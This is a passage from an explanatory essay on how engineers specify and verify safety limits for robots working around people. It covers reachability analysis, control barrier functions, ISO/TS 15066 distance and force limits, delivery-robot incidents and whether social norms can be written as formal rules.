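# Specifying the safe set for robots that work around people: provable limits and socially acceptable behaviour

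## Safe sets, safety filters and what a proof of safety assumes

Robots that deliver food along pavements, carry supplies through hospitals or tidy kitchens share their space with people, and somebody has to decide what they must never do. Control theory is the mathematics of steering physical systems. Given a set of forbidden situations and a model of how the robot moves, an engineer can often use it to prove that the robot will never enter any of them, and to derive the commands that keep it out. Engineers call the result *verified limits*, or a control envelope. The forbidden situations are an input to the mathematics, and around people many of them have little to do with injury and concern how close to pass, when to wait or what to leave alone.

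In October 2019 Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student at the University of Pittsburgh who uses a power wheelchair, was crossing a four-lane street towards a kerb ramp where a Starship Technologies delivery robot had stopped. The robot did not move or touch her, but the traffic light turned green while she was still in the road, and she forced her chair up the kerb beside the ramp in a panic, as she wrote in CityLab (2019). The university paused its tests of the robots, The Pitt News reported in *Pitt pauses testing of Starship robots due to safety concerns* (2019), and resumed them after Starship changed its software, according to Axios in *Sidewalk robots get legal rights as "pedestrians"*.

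A robot can stop in someone's way and still satisfy a proof of collision avoidance. In *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) used a theorem prover to verify several notions of safety for wheeled robots. One of these, passive safety, requires the robot to keep a positive distance from every obstacle while it is moving. A robot that is standing still when somebody runs into it has met this specification, and they warn that such a robot may "go kamikaze and stop in unsafe places". Something similar happened in West Hollywood in September 2025, when a Serve Robotics robot cut across the path of Mark Chaney, who has cerebral palsy and was riding a mobility scooter, and then stopped suddenly. The company described the stop as the robot's fail-safe state. The Los Angeles Times, in *Viral collision of delivery robot and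 man in mobility scooter* (2025), reported that the stop made Chaney hit the robot, while CBS News, in *West Hollywood man with cerebral palsy voices concerns after collision* (2025), reported that the robot hit him. If the Los Angeles Times account is right, the robot satisfied passive safety throughout, because it had already stopped when they collided.

Mitsch and colleagues also verified a stricter property, passive friendly safety, which requires the robot to leave others enough room to stop. This requirement would have ruled out the manoeuvre in West Hollywood but made no difference in Pittsburgh, where Ackerman had plenty of room to stop and needed the ramp. It doesn't matter here whether either robot's software carried a formal proof, since a robot with one could have done the same.

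### Failure set, unsafe set, safe set

A *state* is a list of numbers that describes the robot and the relevant parts of its surroundings, such as its position, speed, heading and distance to the nearest person. The *failure set* contains the states that count as having already failed. These usually include any state in which the robot is touching a person, but the mathematics works for almost any set, so a designer could also include being closer than a metre to someone or waiting on a kerb ramp.

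A robot that has not yet failed may already be unable to avoid failure, so checking only for current failure is not enough. For example, a robot moving at 1 m/s that needs 0.5 m to stop will hit a person's shins 0.4 m ahead, even if it brakes immediately. The fundamental problem of the field, according to *Human-AI Safety* (2024), is that an action that breaks no limit now can lead to states from which every continuation breaks one. The *unsafe set*, technically called the backward reachable tube, therefore consists of the failure set and all states from which the robot can no longer avoid failure. The *safe set* contains the remaining states, from which the robot can stay out of the failure set for ever.

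*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference between the failure set and the unsafe set with a car driving through a forest. The failure set is where the trees are, and it is the same for every vehicle. The unsafe set also includes the positions and speeds from which this particular car cannot avoid hitting a tree, so worse brakes make it larger. Usage varies in the literature, and *Safety filtering of robotic manipulation under environment uncertainty* (2025) notes that authors often extend "failure state" to cover every state from which catastrophe is inevitable.

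The proofs establish *forward invariance*. A set is forward invariant under a given controller if every trajectory that starts in the set stays in it. Nagumo found the key condition in the 1940s (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, *Control Barrier Functions*, 2019). At every point on the edge of the set, the motion has to run along the edge or back inwards. A proof can therefore examine the edge point by point instead of following every possible future of the robot, which would be hopeless.

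Ames and colleagues trace this idea of safety to Leslie Lamport's 1977 work on the correctness of computer programs. In Lamport's sense, safety means that bad things do not happen, and its counterpart, liveness, means that good things eventually do. A robot parked on a kerb ramp therefore counts as safe unless the specification lists blocking the ramp as a bad thing.

### Two ways to compute the limits

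*Reachability analysis* works out the unsafe set from the failure set and the robot's dynamics. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, are explicit about the order of events: a domain expert specifies the failure set, and only then does the computation start. It needs two ingredients. One is a function l(s) that measures how far state s is from failure, negative inside the failure set and positive outside, usually a plain distance. The other is a model f(s, u) of the next state when the robot applies command u in state s. The computation looks for a value V(s) for every state such that

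V(s) = min{ l(s), max over u of V(f(s, u)) }.

The inner part picks the command that leads to the state with the highest V, and the outer minimum takes the smaller of that value and the present margin. V(s) is thus the smallest margin the robot will ever have if it chooses the best commands from now on. In the simplest procedure, a computer starts with V equal to l and applies the right-hand side to all states repeatedly until nothing changes. On the first pass, V turns negative at states from which failure is unavoidable within one step, on the next pass at states from which it is unavoidable within two, and so on. At the end, the states with V below zero form the unsafe set, and the rest form the largest possible safe set. The method is usually named after Hamilton and Jacobi, after the differential equation that replaces the recursion in continuous time.

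Suppose a robot is 0.4 m from a person and approaching at 1 m/s, the required gap is 0.1 m, and the robot needs 0.5 m to stop. Then l is +0.3 m, because the robot is still 0.3 m short of violating the gap. Full braking is the best command, but the robot would still overshoot by 0.2 m, which would bring l down to −0.2 m. The recursion sets V to the smaller of these two values, −0.2 m, so the state is in the unsafe set even though the robot has not yet violated the gap.

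The tutorial *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to a simulated car with five state variables on a race track. Its plots show the safe set shrinking away from the track's edges as speed increases, because a faster car needs more room to stop or turn. The method's main weakness is that memory and computing time grow exponentially with the number of state variables, and grid-based solvers reach their limit at about six. Neural networks can approximate V for much larger systems, but the safety guarantee does not automatically hold for the approximation.

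A *control barrier function* gets to forward invariance without solving for V everywhere. It is a function h of the state that is zero or positive on the safe set, and for which some available command always satisfies

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant. This linear form, which *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) also uses, is the simplest; the general definition allows any strictly increasing function of h that passes through zero. The condition is a speed limit on the approach to the boundary. When h is large the robot may close in quickly. As h shrinks, so does the permitted rate, and at h = 0 the function may not fall any further, which is Nagumo's condition again. A robot that uses up its whole allowance sees h decay exponentially towards zero without crossing it. Some older versions required that h never fall at all, so that a robot could not have approached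 a person even from across a hall. There is also a practical bonus in the modern version, which Ames and colleagues stress: if noise or a modelling error does push the state outside, the same condition drives it back.

Nobody has a general method for finding h. Systematic constructions exist for some classes of machine, but the safe set they produce is often smaller than the largest possible one.

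Either method can drive a *safety filter*, a module between the robot's motors and its *nominal policy*, the controller that pursues the task. With a barrier function, the filter solves a small optimisation problem at every control cycle to find, among all commands u that satisfy dh/dt ≥ −αh, the one closest to the nominal command. If the nominal command already satisfies the condition, it passes through unchanged. With a value function, the filter can switch between commands, letting the nominal one through as long as the next state has V ≥ 0 and otherwise substituting the safest one. Wang and colleagues note that switching intervenes as late as possible but can make the robot jerk back and forth at the boundary, while the barrier version corrects smoothly. In both cases the nominal policy may be anything, including a neural network or a person with a joystick, because the proof covers only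 the commands that leave the filter.

### A robot approaches a standing person

Let a robot drive at speed v straight towards a person who stands still at distance d. It can brake at a metres per second squared at most, and the designer requires a gap of at least d0. The obvious candidate, h = d − d0, does not work. Its rate of change is −v, in which the commanded acceleration does not appear, so a fast robot can reach the boundary with no means of stopping there. Chen, Sun and Liu (2025), in *Dexterous Safe Control for Humanoids in Cluttered Environments*, describe the usual repair, which is to bring speed into the function. The braking distance from speed v is v²/(2a), so take

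h = d − d0 − v²/(2a).

This is the margin that would be left over if the robot braked as hard as it could from now on. With u for the commanded acceleration, dh/dt = −v − (v/a)u. Requiring this to be at least −αh and solving for u gives, for any speed above zero,

u ≤ a(αh/v − 1).

The filter only has to keep the acceleration at or below this ceiling. Far from the person, the ceiling is higher than the motors can reach. Where αh equals v, it drops to zero, and the robot may no longer speed up. At the boundary, where h = 0, the ceiling is −a, which is the robot's full braking. An admissible command therefore exists at every point of the set, and the robot never leaves it. Reachability analysis gives the same result. With l = d − d0, the best command is full braking, the closest approach is d − v²/(2a), and V equals h.

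A robot moving at v = 1 m/s with braking deceleration a = 1 m/s² needs 0.5 m to stop. It must therefore begin full braking at least 0.6 m from the person if the required gap is 0.1 m, and at least 1.7 m away if the gap is 1.2 m. A barrier filter brakes more gently and starts sooner. With α at 2 per second, it begins to slow a cruising robot at 1.1 m and 2.2 m respectively. Most people would immediately feel the difference between a robot that stops 0.1 m from their body and one that stops out of arm's reach.

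The proof is the same for both because d0 is a constant. Differentiating h removes it, and the ceiling on u has the same form whatever its value. Mitsch and colleagues' condition for stationary obstacles, that the distance must exceed v²/(2b), where b is the braking power, is this example with d0 set to zero. They leave such quantities as symbols so that one proof covers every robot of the kind. This generality is useful, but it means the theorem gives no reason to choose one value of d0 over another.

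### What the proof takes as given

Any guarantee that the robot stays in the safe set depends on assumptions, one of which is that the model of its dynamics is accurate. Suppose the proof assumes the robot can brake at 1 m/s², but on a wet floor it manages only half that. It starts to brake 0.6 m from the person, as the proof prescribes, but needs a full metre to stop and reaches the person at about 0.63 m/s. Engineers can guard against this by assuming a worst case, and more recent filters update their model with data collected as the robot runs. Mitsch and colleagues acknowledge that verification can show that a model is free of errors but not that it is realistic, so they add monitors that compare the model with reality at run time.

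The proof also assumes an accurate *state estimate*. The filter uses the distance measured by the sensors, so an error of 0.1 m can eliminate a required gap of 0.1 m, and h does not include a person the camera misses. Here too, a proof can account for a known error. Mitsch and colleagues verified versions with bounded sensor uncertainty, and one in which the robot is responsible only for collisions with what it could see.

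Harder to pin down is the *bound on what people do*. The person in the example stood still. For obstacles that move at up to speed V, Mitsch and colleagues let the robot accelerate only if the distance exceeds

v²/(2b) + V·v/b + (A/b + 1)(A·ε²/2 + ε(v + V)),

where A is its greatest acceleration and ε the longest time between two control decisions. Put in 1 m/s for the robot's speed, 1 m/s² for both acceleration and braking, and a tenth of a second between decisions. Against something that never moves, the robot needs 0.71 m. Against a person who might walk towards it at 1.5 m/s it needs 2.51 m, which on an ordinary pavement amounts to staying at home. And this buys only passive safety. The friendlier notion also has to assume a reaction time and a braking ability for the person.

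Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control*, consider it impractical to fix a bound on human behaviour in advance, so they offer a probabilistic guarantee instead. Their filter uses data to estimate how wrong its predictions of people tend to be, and widens or narrows its safety margin to match. In simulated crowds, it led to markedly fewer collisions than the baselines. However, the guarantee covers only one time step at a time, which makes it much weaker than a guarantee that the robot will never be unsafe. For example, if a step lasts a tenth of a second and each is safe with 99 per cent probability, a minute beside a pedestrian contains 600 steps, each with a 1 per cent chance of being unsafe. Those chances add up to more than 100 per cent, so their sum puts no useful limit on the risk over the whole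 minute.

Sometimes no command can meet all the limits at once. Chen, Sun and Liu worked with a 29-joint humanoid whose filter had to satisfy more than 200 constraints together in cluttered spaces, and the optimisation problem frequently had no solution. A humanoid surrounded by a crowd, for example, may be unable to avoid contact. Their method then relaxes the limits as little as possible. Each limit a designer adds, including social ones, makes such conflicts more likely.

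The remaining assumption, the *failure set*, differs in kind from the others. An engineer can measure friction on a wet floor, calibrate a depth camera, and collect data on how fast people walk, but no comparable instrument exists for d0, so in practice the designer picks a number. *Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety* (2026) observes that safety in motion planning has often meant avoiding collisions, and that filters give their guarantees relative to a predefined set. Wang and colleagues list as open problems that limits may change while a robot is in use and that nobody can specify them completely in advance.

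### Physical harm, norms and preferences

How bad this is depends on what kind of limit the number represents. *Physical harm* means injury to people or animals and damage to things. People broadly agree that a robot should not cause it, and an international standard, ISO 13482, covers the hazards of personal-care robots. In *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*, Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026) deliberately consider only physical harm, leaving out privacy and wider social harms, but still find the failure set hard to write down. In their example, a robot has to move a desk lamp whose cord has caught on the handle of a glass pitcher. The arm touches nothing along its path, but the cord tightens and pulls the pitcher off the table. They conclude that passing a safety check shows only that an action satisfied one particular representation of the requirement. Nakamura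 and colleagues add failures such as coffee overflowing or dishes falling when a robot pulls out a mug too fast, and propose learning such failure sets from labelled examples. Although such failures are hard to specify, everyone who sees the broken pitcher will agree that something went wrong.

A *social norm* is a group's shared expectation about how one ought to behave in a kind of situation, such as the expectation that vehicles give way to walkers on a pavement. A *preference* is what a particular person wants, whether or not anyone else shares or expects it. For example, one resident may want a robot never to come up from behind.

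John Roberts, a Chicago resident, liked the delivery robots at first. Then his family had to dodge one on a walk, which felt "a little off", he told MyJoyOnline in *'We had to get out of the way'*, because they were on the one strip reserved for walking. In the same article, Starship, which runs robots in Sheffield, England, calls them perfectly safe. Roberts and Starship need not disagree about the facts, because they have different failure sets in mind. Another Chicago pedestrian, quoted in Moe and Andrews's *Make Room for Robots* (2026), remembered that "we instinctively got out of its way". In the notation above, h stayed positive because the humans increased d, so a good collision record may be due in large part to people stepping aside.

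Trevor Thomas, who manages the delivery-robot programme in Santa Monica, where one company runs 50 to 100 robots, told Next City in *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?* that complaints are infrequent, though people occasionally report brusque treatment by a robot. This is weak evidence that such encounters are less common than viral videos suggest, because few people who step off a pavement to avoid a robot write to the city about it.

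A robot can also endanger someone by breaking a social norm. The robot in Pittsburgh blocked a kerb ramp, which left Ackerman in danger from cars.

The designer's last assumption, that the failure set is the right one, is much harder to meet for norms and preferences because most of them are unstated. People rarely formulate a norm until something breaks it, and developers then update the software, as Starship did. At least a dozen Coco Robotics robots jammed a Chicago pavement, some trying to get out and others standing still. This could have happened without any robot violating a limit on its own distance to people. CBS News reported in *Video of Coco delivery robot swarm in Lincoln Park goes viral* that the company apologised for a deployment error and later added safeguards.

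The distances people keep from each other, which anthropologists have tried to tabulate, also depend on context. A robot that stops 0.1 m from someone is unremarkable in a full lift but alarming in an empty corridor. The norms also have exceptions. A robot whose safety filter enforces a gap of 1.2 m will provably never hand anybody a cup from close by. A person who holds out a hand for the cup has tacitly suspended the norm for a few seconds, but the filter still enforces it.

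They also differ between people. The disability rights advocate Haben Girma (2020) described meeting a delivery robot while out with a guide dog, Mylo. Girma hoped it would detect a pedestrian and roll away, but it stayed put, and Mylo sat down. Many sighted people would have walked around the robot and forgotten about it.

Mathematically, all these difficulties require the margin l(s) to become l(s, c), where c stands for the setting, the people in it and what they currently want. Part of c is invisible to any sensor, and c changes for reasons that no model of the robot's motion includes. If a person who was happy with 0.1 m becomes uneasy and wants 1.2 m, a robot standing 0.8 m away ends up inside the failure set without having moved. Forward invariance covers only trajectories that start in the safe set, so the guarantee no longer applies. The same problem arises in a milder form for physical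 harm, as when the cup a robot carries turns out to be full, but it is routine for norms and preferences.

### Five views of where the limits should come from

One response is to verify only the limits on physical harm and leave social norms to the unverified part of the robot's software. A more ambitious view holds that experts can write social norms as formal rules precise enough for a filter to enforce. Others distrust rules written without observing people, and would have robots infer the limits from what people do, including the shortcuts they could take but don't. Another group would have robots learn the limits from what people tell them through instructions, corrections and labelled examples of what went wrong. The most recent view is that general-purpose AI models, because they are trained on a vast record of human life, can infer from a scene which norms apply.

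## The view that only physical harm belongs in the verified limits

Many standards engineers and control theorists would verify only the limits that prevent injury. The safety filter would enforce those limits, and the planner would handle socially acceptable behaviour, for example by weighing a close pass against a longer route. A robot built this way could still stop on a kerb ramp. Its makers would then change the planner, much as Starship changed its software after the Pittsburgh incident, and the proof about injuries would still hold. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that most also concentrated on physical safety.

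This view has several strengths. Engineers can measure the force of a blow with a gauge, but they have no such instrument for rudeness. Bodies also seem to vary less between countries than manners do. A crushed finger is an injury anywhere, but a passing distance that is comfortable in one country may be insulting in another. Leaving out social norms also makes the limits less likely to conflict with each other.

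The strongest argument for this view comes from certification. A *safety function* is a part of the control system that prevents harm, such as a speed limit or a protective stop, and standards limit how often it may fail. *New standards for industrial robots* (Ferraro, Freda and Pera, 2025) reports that one option for most industrial robots is a failure probability below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or about one failure in 2.3 million hours. Suppose a filter also had to judge from camera images whether a person minds being approached, and was wrong only once in 10,000 judgements. At ten judgements a second, it would make a mistake about every 17 minutes. Many of those mistakes would be harmless, and they would tend to come in clusters, but the error rate would be nearly seven orders of magnitude above the failure limit.

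Certified limits also have to hold whatever the rest of the software does. The German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV) publishes guidance for installers on measuring the force of a robot's contact with a person. This guidance, *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), requires installers to disregard any limit on force or speed that is not itself a safety function. The ordinary program may move the arm gently, but installers cannot rely on that, because somebody may later change the program. In practice, whether the limits hold still depends partly on the program. DGUV lists a program change among the reasons to repeat the measurements, and a new path can, for instance, bring the edge of a tool against a different part of the body.

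### Keeping far enough away

ISO 10218 is the international safety standard for industrial robots. A 2016 supplement, ISO/TS 15066, added rules for robots that share a workspace with people, and ISO (2025) moved most of its content into the new edition of ISO 10218-2. The two main ways to protect people from a robot that moves by itself are to make it stop before anyone reaches it and to limit its force so that contact does no harm. The annex on distances is normative, so an installer who claims conformity must follow it, but the annex on contact limits is only informative.

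The protective separation distance in ISO/TS 15066 is a sum. For constant walking and driving speeds it comes to

S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r·T_r + B + C + Z.

Here v_h is the speed at which the person approaches, v_r the robot's speed, T_r the time the robot takes to react and T_s the time it then takes to stop. B is the distance the robot covers while stopping. C allows for a hand or arm that reaches in before the sensors register it, and Z for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

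For example, a person walks at 1.6 m/s towards a robot that moves at 1 m/s, reacts in 0.1 s and stops in another 0.3 s. The person covers 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 m before the robot stops. The robot covers 0.10 m while it reacts and, if it brakes evenly, 0.15 m while it stops. Together they cover 0.89 m. If the designer allows 0.85 m for an outstretched arm and 0.10 m for measurement errors, the robot has to start reacting when the person is still 1.84 m away.

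Most of the 0.89 m is the distance the person walks before the robot stops, so faster reactions and shorter stops save space mainly by giving the person less time to walk. With the same reaction time and brakes, a robot moving at 0.25 m/s brakes to a stop in 0.075 s and needs 0.31 m before allowances. The condition Mitsch and colleagues verified for moving obstacles also gives 0.89 m for the original case, provided the robot does not speed up during its reaction time. The industrial rule therefore has the same failure set as passive safety, and it also permits a robot to stop in someone's way.

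### Limiting the force of contact

A person and a robot can't keep their distance when they pass parts to each other at a workbench, so the installer uses *power and force limiting*, which permits contact up to a limit for each region of the body. The robot has to meet both of DGUV's limits, one for pressure, which matters most when an edge or corner presses on the skin, and one for total force, which matters when a padded surface spreads the load.

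The table shows the limits that ISO/TS 15066 adopted for clamping, in which the robot traps a part of the body. It also shows the limits that *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (Behrens, Pliske and colleagues, 2022) proposed after new experiments. Where a region contains several measuring points, the table gives the range. A newton is about the weight of 100 g, so 140 N on a hand is like a weight of 14 kg.

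| Body region | Pressure, ISO/TS 15066 (N/cm²) | Force, ISO/TS 15066 (N) | Pressure, 2022 proposal (N/cm²) | Force, 2022 proposal (N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skull and forehead | 110–130 | 130 | 50–110 | 60–110 |
| Face | 110 | 65 | 40 | 40 |
| Neck | 140–210 | 150 | 60–70 | 50–70 |
| Back and shoulders | 160–210 | 210 | 60 | 60–110 |
| Chest | 120–170 | 140 | 50 | 60–80 |
| Abdomen | 140 | 110 | 50 | 60 |
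| Pelvis | 210 | 180 | 140 | 90 |
| Upper arms and elbows | 190–220 | 150 | 50–70 | 70–100 |
| Lower arms and wrists | 180–190 | 160 | 50–70 | 80–100 |
| Hands and fingers | 190–300 | 140 | 60–170 | 120–160 |
| Thighs and knees | 220–250 | 220 | 70–110 | 140–160 |
| Lower legs | 210–220 | 130 | 70–130 | 130–150 |

The ISO/TS 15066 limits double for a brief knock in free space, after which the person can move away, except on the skull, forehead and face. DGUV wants installers to rule out contact with the head by design, and allows no contact with sensitive areas such as the eyes and larynx.

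### How the limits were obtained

The pressure limits come from an experiment at the University of Mainz. DGUV's *Pain threshold map* describes how researchers held each of about 100 volunteers still and pressed a metal plunger, 14 mm square with rounded edges, against 29 points on the body. The force rose by 2 to 5 newtons per second until the volunteer pushed a button to report that the pressure was starting to hurt. Three readings at each point produced about 9,000 measurements. *Pressure pain thresholds* (Geissler, Letzel and colleagues, 2017) adds that 57 of the volunteers were men and 40 were manual labourers, and that both groups had comparatively high thresholds.

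DGUV's institute for occupational safety derived the force limits from 180 publications on injuries, so volunteers' reports of pain determine only the pressure limits. The force limits mark the onset of harm too slight to count as a minor injury on the scale that trauma researchers use. The pressure limits often matter more, however, because DGUV finds that when a robot clamps a hand or forearm, pressure from the edges of tools and workpieces is usually the deciding factor.

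A3, the American trade association for automation, summarises the idea behind ISO/TS 15066 as contact that causes neither pain nor injury. But each pressure limit is the third quartile of the volunteers' pain thresholds, so about three quarters of them reported pain at or below that pressure. The committee could have chosen the first quartile instead. In Behrens and colleagues' statistical model, a blunt clamp on a fingertip hurts a quarter of people by about 67 N and three quarters by about 151 N. Measurements alone are not enough to choose between these two forces, because the choice depends on how many people it is acceptable to hurt.

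Behrens and colleagues tested 112 volunteers at 28 points, leaving out the neck muscle on medical advice. They clamped each point with a similar apparatus and also struck it with a pendulum, a little faster each time, until the volunteer said "stop". Sleep masks and headphones playing nature sounds kept people from tensing before a blow. At many points men tolerated more than women. In the model, the median threshold for a blunt clamp on the breastbone is about 37 N for women and 70 N for men, so bodies differ more than the argument for physical limits suggests. The proposed limits are based on a workforce that is 70 per cent male.

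The results also differ between laboratories. Behrens and colleagues repeated the Mainz procedure with eleven people and compared the pressures at which 90 per cent of each group had reported pain. The Mainz values were on average 2.8 times as high, and for the abdomen the two values were 335 and 49 N/cm². Eleven people is a small sample, but a gap this large probably has more to do with the instruments than with the volunteers. The Mainz pressure for the abdomen also seems impossible to reconcile with the total force of 36 N that the same team reported there. In *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots*, Park, Han and colleagues (2019) measured thresholds in 90 Korean men that are much closer to the lower values. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, a trial with 37 people, also found considerable variation between studies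 and attributes it to differences in contact conditions. ISO has meanwhile drafted contact limits for machinery in general, but the entry for its *Safety of machinery* (2025) shows that the draft went back to the committee unpublished.

The disagreement matters in practice for a class of robots that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1 defines as weak by construction, with a moving mass of at most 10 kg, a top speed of 250 mm/s and a maximum force of 50 N. Ferraro and colleagues calculate that 50 N on half a square centimetre gives 100 N/cm², which is below every pressure limit derived from Mainz but above most of the limits proposed in 2022.

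Better instruments could settle some of this, but they would still measure what people report. DGUV defines the pain threshold as something a person perceives and evaluates in the brain, and notes that it varies between people and in the same person over time. DGUV's *Human mechanical strain limits (pain thresholds)* (2015) classes these low-level contacts as unpleasant events, not injuries. Behrens and colleagues question how objective such limits can be, since emotions affect pain, and worry that the limits make robots needlessly slow. Bruising or swelling starts at roughly three times the load at which pain starts, so they want a wider discussion of whether standards should permit higher loads.

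Even the "physical" limit therefore rests partly on what people say they will tolerate. Pain is still easier to test than politeness, because an experimenter can apply a known pressure and check the result against visible damage. But the method, in which a volunteer presses a button when a stimulus becomes unpleasant, would work just as well with a robot driving towards the volunteer, so the Mainz experiment is as much a precedent for measuring social limits as an argument for leaving them out.

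### When touch is the task

A robot that helps somebody into a jacket cannot stay 0.89 m away. A planner that treats every touch as a failure may simply freeze, as Li, Figueroa and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Safe and Efficient Motion Planning with Uncertain Human Dynamics*, point out. They count a state as safe if the robot is not touching the person, or if the impact would be harmless:

‖p_R − p_H‖ > 0 or Ω ≤ Ω_max, where Ω = (1 + e)·‖v_R − v_H‖ / (1/m_R + 1/m_H).

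The symbols p, v and m stand for the positions, velocities and masses of the robot (R) and the person (H), and e for how strongly they rebound. Ω measures how hard a collision would be. If the moving part of the robot has a mass of 3 kg, the person's forearm has a mass of 1.5 kg, and they do not rebound, Ω is numerically equal to their relative speed in metres per second. An Ω_max of 0.3, one of the values used in the simulations, would then permit contact at up to 0.3 m/s. The failure set now includes only contact harder than Ω_max, rather than all contact, so the safe set is larger.

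Li and colleagues had a robot pull a sleeveless jacket onto a person's arm and compared this definition with one that allowed no collisions. With the armhole set at 8 or 8.5 cm, the robot that could touch the arm was much more efficient. At 9 cm they found little difference, presumably because the robot then had enough room to avoid the arm.

Their guarantee holds with a chosen probability for the whole interaction, so it is stronger than the step-by-step guarantee of Gonzales and colleagues. It assumes that the person's movements follow a fixed, though unknown, rule and that a robot at rest cannot hurt anyone. In the experiments, they replaced the theory's cautious uncertainty bounds with a fixed value so that the robot could finish the task, so the proof does not strictly cover those runs. Ω depends only on relative speed, so a sleeve that slowly tightens around an arm keeps Ω near zero,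 even though the industrial limits are strictest for clamping.

Defenders of physical limits can fairly cite this work as support, since the failure set changed with the task but still contained only physical harm. However, somebody had to decide that the task was dressing. A passing delivery robot that brushed a stranger's arm just as gently would also satisfy Ω ≤ Ω_max, but the stranger would probably object.

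### The rules in late 2026

The industrial limits were not meant for the general public. ISO 10218 covers workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, where the people near the robot are working adults, and DGUV's guidance excludes household and service robots. The volunteers in the Mainz experiments were between 18 and 66. A robot that dresses frail people or encounters children on a pavement needs other limits, which these experiments do not provide.

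The relevant standard for personal-care robots is ISO 13482. Tsai and colleagues' position paper of October 2026 cites the 2014 edition, which ISO confirmed in 2020. The standard covers hazards to people and, where relevant, to domestic animals and property.

Robots that have to balance, including most humanoids, can fall over when the power goes off, so an emergency stop that simply cuts the power is itself a hazard. ZDNet Korea reported in February 2026 that more than 120 experts from 17 countries were working on a standard for such machines, ISO 25785-1. ISO approved the project in May 2025 and aims to publish the standard around May 2028. It is for industrial robots, and its drafters are trying to avoid overlap with ISO 13482, so it may not settle the requirements for a humanoid in a kitchen.

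European law already covers more than physical injury. The EU Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) is due to replace the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Its requirements on moving parts cover both dangerous contact and the "psychological stress" that interaction with a machine may cause. Manufacturers must adapt their precautions to whether people only share a space with the machine or also interact with it. The directive already required them to reduce operators' psychological stress, but under ergonomics rather than moving parts. DGUV's 2017 guidance also listed psychological hazards among those particular to workplaces with collaborative robots.

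A defender of purely physical limits could reply that the regulation does not specify where in the robot's software the precautions belong. A planner that makes the robot approach people slowly and from the front might satisfy it without any change to the safety filter. The regulation also sets no numerical limit on stress that a filter could enforce. Technical standards usually supply such numbers, but ÚNMS SR's *STN EN ISO 10218-2* (2025), the Slovak edition of the European standard, still refers to the requirements of the 2006 directive.

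### The lamp and the pitcher

Tsai and colleagues, at Berkeley, also consider only physical harm, and the only reason they give is consistency with ISO 13482. That is a reason for having a common scope, but it leaves open whether norms could be verified too. They make an exception for privacy and social harms that lead a robot to cause physical harm. This exception could matter a good deal in practice, since it seems to cover the robot on the kerb ramp in Pittsburgh.

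Their own desk lamp example counts against the view that physical limits are the easy part. The arm could keep the required distance from every person and stay below every force limit listed above while the lamp's cord drags the glass pitcher off the table. To prevent the damage, the robot has to detect that the cord is caught and predict what will happen when it tightens.

If the robot cannot see where the cord runs, Tsai and colleagues say it should look from another angle or ask the user. If it still cannot tell, it should move the lamp only in a way that is safe in either case, or leave it alone. They propose testing this by changing only the route of the cord, while keeping the request and the positions of both objects the same, and a robot that behaves identically in both versions has not understood the hazard. This is a thought experiment, and the paper reports no trials of its own.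 Tsai and colleagues also distinguish the *validity* of a protection, meaning that the active limits still express what safety requires, from its *viability*, meaning that the robot still has a safe way to meet them.

In a test that Tsai and colleagues cite, a robot arm carrying water stopped in 0.73 s when its controller did not account for the liquid, but the water tilted by 22.3 degrees and spilled. When the controller did account for it, the tilt fell to 5.3 degrees and the stop took 0.87 s. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 0.22 m in the extra 0.14 s, so the protective separation distance must grow by at least that much if the robot is to avoid both a collision and a spill. The correct distance therefore depends on whether the cup is full, and if the water is hot, a spill may do more harm than a light bump. Temperature is harder to detect than fullness, since a hot glass can look exactly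 like a cold one.

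## The view that social norms can be written as formal rules

A robot carrying hot water should keep further away from people than one carrying an empty cup. Anyone can read this rule, object to it or suggest an exception. Once someone puts a number on "further", a safety filter can enforce the rule with the same mathematics as a limit on collisions. Supporters of written rules therefore see no reason to limit verification to physical harm. When a company leaves politeness to the planner, outsiders can only guess what behaviour the company intended. If the company writes a list of rules, it can show them to a regulator or a disability group before the robot goes out on the street, and use software to check them for contradictions.

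### Fixed zones around people

In *The Hidden Dimension* (1966), the anthropologist Edward Hall divided the space around a person into four zones. Intimate distance extends to about 0.45 m from the body, personal distance to 1.2 m and social distance to 3.6 m, with public distance beyond that. *SoGuDiff* (2026), a paper on robot navigation, describes personal space as the most widely modelled social norm. A filter that enforces a gap d0 of 1.2 m keeps a robot out of the two inner zones. However, Hall's figures come mainly from middle-class adults in the north-eastern United States, and they describe the distances people keep from each other, not from machines.

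Navigation software usually treats such zones more loosely, as penalties that the planner adds when it scores a route. Suppose the penalty for entering somebody's personal zone equals that for 3 m of extra driving. The robot will then take a 2 m detour around the person but cut through the zone if the detour is 4 m. A safety filter would never let it cut through, however long the detour.

*SoGuDiff* also lists conventions that need a richer kind of rule than a single distance, such as passing on a consistent side, respecting groups and moving so that others can tell where the robot is going.

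### "Reasonable" driving in four parameters

The best-known attempt to formalise a vague social standard comes from work on self-driving cars. The legal *duty of care* requires people to take reasonable care not to harm others, and courts clarify over time what counts as reasonable. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a driving technology company, proposed a mathematical interpretation of this duty called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. It formalises five common-sense rules, including that a driver should not hit anyone from behind and that right of way is "given, not taken".

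For a car following another in the same lane, the minimum safe distance is

d_min = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max),

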